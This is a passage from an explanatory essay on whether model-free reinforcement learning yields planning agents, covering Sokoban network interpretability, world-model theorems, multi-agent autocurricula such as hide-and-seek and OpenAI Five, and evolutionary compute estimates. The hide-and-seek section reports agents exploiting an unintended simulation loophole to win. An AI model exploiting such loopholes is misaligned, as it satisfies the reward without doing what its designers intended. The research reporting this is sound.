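| ATreeC | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Yes | 12% | 56% |

A high score could still come from good heuristics, so Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour typical of planners. They forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The pause gave the networks more time to compute but no new information, yet DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM without the board layout didn't improve. DRC(3,3)'s performance also fell only 3.5% when it was trained on four boxes and tested on seven, while I2A's had fallen 34% in earlier work.

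Unexpectedly, networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse on their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did on theirs. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels provides a natural curriculum, in which success on some levels helps the agent progress to harder ones. If that's right, variety makes planning more worthwhile than memorising and also gives training a path towards planning.

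Explicit, hand-designed search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Finding plans in the hidden state

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and examined its hidden state. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from the numbers inside a network. One probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square. Fifty steps ahead, its predictions were still right at least 90% of the time.

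An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore edited the hidden state so that the probe would predict a different direction, and checked whether the box then moved that way. On difficult levels this worked 49% of the time on average, but many of the requested moves would have ruined the level, and the network seemed to resist them. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the player's predicted route succeeded only 7% and 21% of the time on the same two measures.

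The researchers also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles mostly start in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor. At the start of a circle, the probe scored 51% on a standard accuracy measure called F1, compared with 68% at matching moments in other episodes. The score then rose about 60% faster per step than at other times. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to give itself more time to compute, although training did not reward this directly.

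All this supports the view that a plan guides the network's behaviour. But Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was, and the thinking time a level needed didn't track the work that a standard search algorithm had to do on it. The network may instead start with one rough plan and keep repairing it.

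The network's plans also reach only a limited distance. After replacing its output layers so that it could play on larger boards, the researchers tested it on a public collection of levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than its training boards (45%), but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions (13%). On a simple winding corridor, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, regardless of how much computing time it had.

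### Editing the route

Bush and colleagues did similar work at the same time. Their agent was also a DRC(3,3), with 32 numbers per square in each layer, and they trained it for 250 million transitions. Their criterion for planning required an agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them, and they looked for evidence of each.

To look for plans, they trained probes to predict two features of each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers for that square, and they greatly outperformed probes that received the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan square by square.

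The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks to compute, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved. The researchers also saved a copy of the network after every million transitions for the first 50 million. Copies with clearer plans solved more extra levels when given five steps to think, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to plan.

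The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In one level, its first plan is to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route looks short, but the box would block the corridor and stop the player from getting behind it. Over the next few ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that works. In other examples, the network reassigns boxes to different targets, or revises its route when the researchers add or remove a wall. The network may be predicting that its first plan would fail, but it could also have learned a rule that weakens any route through a corridor of that shape, without predicting what would happen there.

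To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route, along with a pattern pointing down the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level the long way. As a control, they made the same edits using patterns from random probes. They tried this with the player's route and with the route of a box:

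| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better, so the agent's behaviour depends on the patterns they found. Results from the random controls for the player's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, perhaps because almost any large disturbance can sometimes divert the agent from the short route. The 200 levels of each type were also less varied than their number suggests, because they were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

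Taufeeque and colleagues could hardly influence the player's route at all, and differences between the levels probably explain most of this apparent contradiction. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans where the boxes should go and then fills in its own movements. In their special levels, the player had to walk to the boxes and could equally well go either way, so an edit to its route didn't conflict with anything. On an ordinary hard level, the box plan largely determines where the player must stand, and it would override the edit.

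### Why it resembles search from both ends

Bush and colleagues noticed that several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of sequences to examine. If a route is ten steps long and there are three options at each step, searching forwards from the start could mean examining 3^10, or about 59,000, sequences. Two five-step searches that meet in the middle would examine only 2 × 3^5, or 486.

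The network's layout suits this method because, at each tick, all squares can simultaneously extend routes by passing information to their neighbours. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the process in more detail in the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. Certain parts of the hidden state hold future moves, and certain groups of weights extend the routes from boxes and targets. Some of those weights encode part of a learned model of how moves change the board, so the network contains at least part of a world model, though perhaps only the part that route-finding requires.

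The comparison with search has limits. A textbook bidirectional search keeps track of the states it has explored and is guaranteed to find a route if one exists, given enough time. The network has no such guarantee, as its failures in the long corridors show.

### From Sokoban to an open world

In these experiments, a standard model-free algorithm found the plans, which refutes the view that model-free training can produce only habits. This is their most useful result for the claim about evolution. The task is very small, however. The agent sees the whole board, every move has a predictable result, and each move changes only a few adjacent squares, whereas a person planning a career has none of these advantages.

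The network's designers also helped it by making its hidden state a map of the board, so it can represent a plan as a set of arrows on the map. The LSTM without this layout solved 74% of levels, compared with 99% for the DRC, and it gained nothing from extra thinking time. In most real tasks, designers can't give a network such a convenient format for its plans.

Some results partly answer this. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which lacks the DRC's recurrent memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a ResNet. But a ResNet still processes the board as an image, so it keeps much of the spatial layout. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence from a DRC playing Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player and move partly at random. This extends the result to a less predictable game, but one still played on a small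 grid.

They say it is still an open question whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment". Larger experiments of the 2016 type, such as DeepMind's in the simulated world XLand, cover far more tasks but provide less evidence about what happens inside the network. Language models that learn to reason through RL are more general still, but they start from pretraining on human text, so they don't test what reward alone can do.

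### What a competent agent must contain

A different approach is to prove that capable agents must have a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

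They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. Above all, they assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have. Because the failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent, an agent can count as competent even at goals where it usually fails.

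The conclusion is that the agent's choices determine the probabilities by which actions change the world. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In words, the error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals and as it gets closer to the best possible performance. Some values give a sense of scale:

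| True probability | Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, an error of 0.02 is small in absolute terms but twice the probability itself, so even an optimal agent at this depth might model rare events poorly.

In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the researcher wants to recover that number from the agent's choices. The agent can press a green button and then try to get at most $k$ openings in ten pulls, or press a red one and try to get more than $k$. When $k = 6$, the green goal has a 35% chance of success, so an optimal agent presses red. When $k = 7$, the chance rises to 62%, so it presses green. Because the agent switches at seven out of ten pulls, the researcher estimates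 the probability as 7/10.

The estimate is less precise for a less competent agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might wrongly press red at $k = 7$, because it would still succeed 38% of the time when the best possible is 62%. But it can't make that mistake at $k = 8$, where red succeeds only 15% of the time and green succeeds 85%. The estimate would therefore be 0.7 or 0.8. Deeper goals reduce the error because they involve more pulls, which make the estimate finer.

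The theorem depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action, nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They use "model-free" to describe the agent, whereas in the claim about evolution the term describes the training algorithm, so their conclusion does not refute that claim. If their theorem's assumptions hold, a successful model-free training run must also produce a world model, which is roughly what proponents of the claim expect.

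The theorem doesn't show that training would find a competent agent, or how much computation that would take. If anything, it makes the task look harder, because training has to at least learn an accurate model of the environment.

It also does not follow that the agent plans. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions, and a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from it, but an agent using it would only be looking up actions. No real network could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network that handles them all has probably found some compact method, and planning with a model is an obvious candidate. This argument from size is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues themselves say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent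 uses it.

They also conclude that theories crediting social life for human abilities might be unnecessary. The goals in their proof are simple either-or navigation tasks for a single agent. If an animal had to get such tasks right the first time, perhaps because mistakes were fatal, this alone would require a world model. For the claim about RL, this means that other learners aren't strictly needed to make world models worthwhile, though they could still matter for training by supplying tasks of gradually increasing difficulty.

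### Extensions and objections from 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to more realistic agents, including those that randomise and those that see only part of their environment. Partial observability was one of the main limitations that Richens and colleagues had listed. The theorem covers a randomising agent only if its failure rate is below one half. With the two buttons, an agent that tosses a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so a failure rate of one half would admit an agent whose choices carry no information. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

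A more basic objection is that no realistic agent is competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Their proof covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, with no memory of earlier states. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but the result undermines the idea that one can extract an ever more accurate model from an imperfect agent simply by giving it deeper goals.

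Lu and colleagues therefore ask what one can infer about a single transition if the agent is competent only at goals that depend on it. For such a transition they prove

$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this allows an error of about 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the original bound. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the steps that matter for its tasks and a very poor model of everything else. The plans in Sokoban are more consistent with a partial model of this kind than with a complete world model. However, the procedure for certifying a transition needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's model is accurate but can't be used to discover unknown facts about the world.

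Two other papers change the form of the goals. In the theorem, the agent is told what to achieve, and researchers recover the model by changing the instructions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label that identifies the task. The agent sees only its own past, so whatever it has learned about its world must be in its memory. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) replaces explicit goals with reward maximisation, the usual setting in RL. Animals evolved without being given a list of goals, so both changes bring the mathematics closer to the claim.

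The experiments are still small. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumptions because it failed completely at some goals. They could still recover an accurate model on average, and its error fell with depth at about the predicted rate, so competence at most goals may be enough to make a model recoverable.

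### World models hidden in value estimates

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about model-free training in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. Richens is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on his theorem. They study whether the Q-values that agents learn for several goals at once contain a model of the environment.

An agent's values for one goal often aren't enough to work out where its actions lead. In a maze with a single exit, the value of a location depends only on its distance from the exit, so two locations at the same distance have the same value. Adding goals can distinguish them. Suppose an action leads to room A, B or C with unknown probabilities. For one goal, the rooms are worth 10, 10 and 0, and the agent values the action at 8, so the probabilities of A and B must add up to 0.8. For another goal, the rooms are worth 10, 0 and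 0, and the agent values the action at 5, so A has a probability of 0.5. That leaves 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

Letcher and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called P-learning. It adjusts a model of the environment until it fits a trained agent's value estimates, whereas Q-learning adjusts the value estimates to fit the environment. In a world of four connected rooms, value estimates for one goal were enough to recover the rules almost perfectly when nothing was random. P-learning needed four goals when there was random wind and 20 when there was random teleporting. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, four goals gave an accurate model. The models recovered from better-performing agents were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy.

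This is evidence that an agent can learn a good model of its environment as a by-product of ordinary model-free training on a few goals. The Reacher model was accurate even about things the agent had never been rewarded for. The agent had trained only to reach positions, but a new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model could reach particular speeds almost as well as possible.

However, the researchers had to extract the model and train that new policy. The original agent contained the information but could not use it for the new goals. A human-level consequentialist would have to apply its model to new goals by itself, as they come up. The Sokoban network does use its plans when it acts, but only to push boxes onto targets. None of these experiments shows a single agent that learned a general model through model-free training and then planned with it towards goals it had never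 trained on.

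## Experiments with many agents in one world, 2018 to 2026

Each Sokoban agent acted alone, whereas the claim about evolution assumes a world full of other learning agents. Between 2018 and 2023, DeepMind and OpenAI ran several large experiments in such worlds. Their agents beat strong human players at two video games and found strategies that nobody had programmed. But the experiments were all games and simulations, and none showed that competition alone would keep producing new abilities.

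### How one agent's progress becomes another's problem

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

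An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other. When an opponent learns to counter a winning strategy, that strategy earns less reward, so ordinary training on reward pushes the agent towards a new one. The agent doesn't need a separate drive to explore, and researchers don't have to do the slow work of designing each challenge by hand.

In a competitive autocurriculum the challenges come from rivals, whereas a cooperative one arises within a group whose members have conflicting interests. Suppose ten people fish in the same lake, and each extra fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it but reduces later catches by 2, a loss that all ten share equally. Whoever catches an extra fish gains 1 and loses only 0.2 from it, so everyone catches one, and each person ends up gaining 1 and losing 2. The group could fine people who overfish, but then somebody has to enforce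 the fines, and everyone would rather leave that job to someone else. If they hire a warden, somebody has to check on the warden. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one such problem always creates another, so a group can face increasingly complex challenges. They also cite experiments in which some RL agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource.

Leibo and colleagues themselves raise the objection that all animals have rivals, yet most have not become nearly as intelligent as humans. They answer that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets them build on old innovations instead of losing and rediscovering them. If they are right, a world full of learning agents isn't enough, because the agents also need a way to keep what they have learned. A neural network keeps its weights from one game to the next, but later training can overwrite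 them.

### Capture the Flag, with evolved rewards

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams in a 3D maze try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. They had no model of the game and no recordings of human play, and they played on many different randomly generated maps.

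A single win or loss after thousands of actions is very little to learn from, and agents trained on this signal alone learned nothing. The researchers therefore trained a population of 30 agents, each with its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. RL trained each agent to collect its internal rewards, while a slower process replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones, whose internal rewards could differ slightly. This is much closer to evolution than ordinary RL is, because selection for winning determined the rewards that each agent learned from.

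The researchers then held a tournament on maps that neither the agents nor the human players had seen. A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people experienced in such games. In a separate test, after practising against the same pair of agents for twelve hours, two professional games testers won only 25% of games.

Some of this advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still did better than the humans.

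Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether they could read 200 yes-or-no facts about the game from the network's internal state. Some were about the past, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and some were about the future, such as whether it would soon be in the opponents' base. The network represented many of them, especially those about the past. After around 200,000 games, a single artificial neuron was active almost exactly when the agent's teammate had the flag. These results are evidence that training on reward can produce a rich description of the current situation. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because the researchers didn't edit these representations to see whether behaviour changed, as the Sokoban researchers later did.

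### OpenAI Five

A game of Dota 2 lasts much longer, about 45 minutes. Two teams of five heroes fight, and an agent makes around 20,000 decisions per game without seeing most of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the game with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that avoids large changes to the policy. Copies of one network with about 159 million weights controlled the team's five heroes. The system learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

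In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions by two games to none. The researchers then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, which count as wins. Without them, it won 99.0%.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items it bought. It received the state of the game as lists of numbers rather than as images of the screen. Unlike in Capture the Flag, the designers used their own knowledge of the game to choose extra rewards in advance, for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say that these rewards were important for successful training.

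The training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second). This is roughly 6.7 × 10^22 operations, about 18 orders of magnitude below the usual estimate for evolution. The figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Playing the games took additional computers. The researchers also changed the game, the network and the training set-up many times during training. A new agent trained from scratch with the final set-up needed about a fifth as much computation and won over 98% of its games against the original.

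In one experiment, the researchers continued a trained agent's training with different discount factors, which set how much weight it gave to later rewards. Agents with a horizon of six to twelve minutes won more often than agents with a horizon of three minutes. So policy-gradient training can connect an action with a reward thousands of steps later, but the result doesn't show that the network predicted the reward when it acted.

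### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of an autocurriculum. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can push objects around and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At every step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and neither team gets any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. The only other reward is a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents get nothing for touching a box or ramp.

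The researchers trained the agents by self-play, again with PPO. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Approximate total games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them before building | 110 million |
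| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box and ramp before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent standing on a box hold it and push itself along, so the box moves with it. A typical run reached the fourth stage after 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours.

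When the researchers removed the walls and started everything in the same place each time, the agents went through only two of the six stages. With random walls and starting positions, they went through all six, even with one agent on each team. Training also stalled at the third stage, with the same amount of computation, unless the part of the network that estimated future rewards could see the whole world during training. These results suggest that putting learning agents together is not enough, since the autocurriculum also needed a varied world and some help from the designers.

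### Foresight or a learned reaction?

Locking up the ramps looks like foresight, because the hiders earn nothing for it at the time and it helps only because of what the seekers would otherwise do later. But memorised rules, such as "before the game starts, lock any loose ramp", could produce the same behaviour, as in the spoiled food example.

Researchers could run a version of the devaluation test by making the ramps too short to be useful, letting the hiders learn this outside the game, and seeing whether they still lock the ramps. Hiders that lock ramps because of what seekers could do with them should stop at once.

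Baker and colleagues tested something different, which was whether experience of hide-and-seek helped agents learn new tasks. They compared these agents with others that started from random weights and with a third group, trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three of the five tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
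- locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites

They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from random weights.

That last result is surprising, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, also did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. A general understanding of how boxes block a path should have helped the hiders. Baker and colleagues think the agents had learned the skills, but that these were so entangled with the rest of the network that further training couldn't easily reuse them. They had also reset the network's final layers first, which may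 have made reuse harder. Still, the result fits better with a collection of reactions suited to one game than with a general ability to work out consequences.

The agents played 270 million games between learning to lock the ramps and learning to ride the boxes. This shows that training was slow to find the second strategy, but it is little evidence of what the network computes once it has found it. Even people who understood the game didn't think of riding the boxes in advance.

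### Many worlds instead of one

Agents trained on one game may learn reactions suited to that game. One remedy is to train them on many different games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a simulated 3D world called XLand for this purpose. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of up to two other players. The goals consist of simple relations. For example, one player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and another might have to stop them. The researchers calculate that there are more than 10^37 different two-player games, not counting differences in landscape.

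Each agent receives its goal as an input, so a single network can play all these games. RL on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't produce capable agents, so the researchers used a program that kept choosing new tasks to suit the agents' current abilities. Each generation of agents also taught the next and gave it new opponents. After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve. It also did well at versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag that it had never played.

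Earning some reward is a low bar, since a player collects it at every moment its goal is satisfied. The agent's behaviour in unfamiliar tasks is more interesting, because it would often try things until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. It couldn't see the reward, so it had to judge from the goal and what was in front of it. That is more flexible than a fixed reaction, but an agent can recognise success without having predicted it.

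*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested whether an agent called AdA could learn the rules of a new task by experiment. It used *XLand 2.0*, the successor to XLand, in which objects can react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a different object appear. The agent often isn't told the rules. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between them while its weights stay fixed. AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. On 30 new tasks written by hand, its scores improved over successive attempts about as quickly as those of human players.

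AdA typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution faster. The hidden rules were new to it, so a memorised answer wouldn't have helped, and it must have learned something about the effects of its actions during the attempts. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing an agent choosing actions for their consequences in a new situation. But AdA failed a task that some human players managed, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

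This result gives only limited support to the claim about evolution, for two reasons. First, AdA's training algorithm, Muesli, includes a learned model that predicts rewards, values and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead, and the researchers call the algorithm model-based. Second, the agent they compared with humans had trained alone. A program selected tasks of suitable difficulty for it, so this kind of adaptation didn't require other learners. The team trained a separate agent for 70 billion steps on a mixture of solo and cooperative tasks, and it learned to divide the work with a copy of itself.

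### Going round in circles

An agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better overall. Rock-paper-scissors shows this in its simplest form. Suppose each new agent trains only against the one before it, and the first agent always plays rock:

| Agent | Always plays | Against the previous agent | Against agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins every game | Wins every game |
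| 3 | Scissors | Wins every game | Loses every game |
| 4 | Rock | Wins every game | Draws every game |

Agent 4 is identical to agent 1, so training another million agents would repeat the same cycle. A researcher who looked only at the third column would miss this and think that training was going very well.

The usual remedy is to train against a variety of past opponents as well as the latest one. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions for this reason, and each Capture the Flag agent trained with 29 others. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool containing equal numbers of all three strategies would end the cycle, because no choice would do better than any other. But once an agent played each option a third of the time, no opponent could gain an advantage over it, and it would have nothing more to learn from the game.

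XLand includes a richer version with coloured spheres. A player gets nothing for holding the yellow sphere if the opponent holds the purple one, nothing for holding purple if the opponent holds black, and nothing for holding black if the opponent holds yellow. Each player can see what the other is doing, so a single policy can learn all three responses and choose between them during the game. The cycle then gives agents a reason to watch and anticipate their opponents.

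To tell progress from cycling, researchers need a fixed standard. Berner and colleagues rated OpenAI Five against reference agents of known skill, and its rating rose throughout training. In the hide-and-seek experiment, by contrast, agents from the first stage were very good at keeping count of hidden boxes, but agents from later stages had lost this ability. An agent can also drop a behaviour as it improves. Leibo and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, stopped using some chess openings it had often played earlier in training, presumably because it had found better ones.

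### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can also depend on each other's habits. Suppose two groups separately learn to walk down a narrow corridor without colliding, and one group always keeps left while the other always keeps right. Both score perfectly in training, but if a member of each group then walks towards the other, they collide every time. Nobody could have predicted this from the training scores alone.

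Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, measures this weakness. It groups agents that have trained together with agents they have never met, in more than 80 scenarios that involve tasks such as sharing resources, returning favours and dividing up work. The standard training algorithms had weaknesses in these tests that their training scores hadn't revealed.

The other experiments provide only limited evidence about whether agents can cooperate with strangers. In the Capture the Flag tournament, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had only a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as evidence that their agents could cooperate with strangers, but a figure this low is weak evidence either way. AdA did better with a copy of itself than with a partner that acted at random, which shows that a competent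 partner helps but not that AdA could work with an unfamiliar one. A human-level agent would need to deal with strangers all the time, so the populations used for this kind of training would probably have to be much more varied.

### When the world runs out of challenges

Opponents give an agent more to learn, but a small world still allows only a limited number of strategies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their hide-and-seek world probably won't produce more than the six stages unless it is changed. After those stages, extra computation would only improve existing skills. The last two stages arose only because the agents found a loophole in the simulated physics that allowed a strategy the designers hadn't intended.

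An autocurriculum can also stop producing new strategies while better ones remain. In one variant of hide-and-seek, hiders got extra reward for food that kept reappearing at different places in the middle of the world. When the food stayed within a small area, they learned to build a shelter large enough to cover all of it. When the area was larger, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. A better strategy probably existed, but the hiders did not learn it because it required too large a change in behaviour.

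Dota 2 leaves agents far more room to improve. The agent that OpenAI retrained from scratch was still improving when the researchers stopped, and they believe it would have continued. But it was improving at the same game with the same 17 heroes, and the claim about evolution depends on a different kind of growth.

AdA provides the best evidence on what happens as training grows. Larger networks did better, especially on harder tasks and when they had more attempts, although the largest wasn't always the best use of a given amount of computation. Larger networks helped less in simpler worlds. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also improved results, more so for the larger network. The researchers suggest that worlds with many agents may be particularly important for further progress because their complexity has no fixed limit, but none of these runs showed new kinds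 of ability continuing to appear as computation grew without designers also enlarging the world.

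## How much computation evolution used, and what matching it would take, 2020 to 2026

The estimate that evolution used 10^41 operations comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she made several estimates from biology. For the largest, she estimated the total computation that animal nervous systems have done since they first appeared. She measured it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

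### Mostly worms

The estimate is a product of two numbers, the time since the first neurons and the computation that all nervous systems together do in a second:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The time is easier to estimate. Almost all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably date from around when animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16. Using a billion years would only triple her figure.

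For the second number, Cotra looked at nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. If there are 10^21 and each nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP a second, together they do 10^25 FLOP a second. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP a second each would do almost as much, but there were no people for nearly all of evolutionary history. Cotra therefore assumes that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode.

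Uncertainty about the number of worms puts the total between 10^40 and 10^42 FLOP. The computation needed to reproduce what a neuron does is even more uncertain. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP a second per worm is about 33 per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a realistic simulation of a neuron's electrical activity, takes 1.2 million FLOP a second per neuron. Using it for every worm would raise the total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

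Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper gave a range of 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, which Bostrom repeated in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of that range also comes from not knowing how detailed the simulated neurons must be. Cotra's figure is towards the lower end.

She treats 10^41 as close to an upper bound because she expects engineers' methods to be at least as efficient as natural selection. The number of worms depends on how many the soil can feed, and a search for intelligence might need far fewer. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still drown in a flood. Engineers can test directly for the abilities they want.

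It isn't a strict bound, though. A summary by the research institute Epoch AI lists Cotra's estimates and the weight she gave each. Three of the estimates assume a network that does as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

| Basis of the estimate | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
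| Brain-like network, seconds to minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Every estimate above is much too low | – | 10% |

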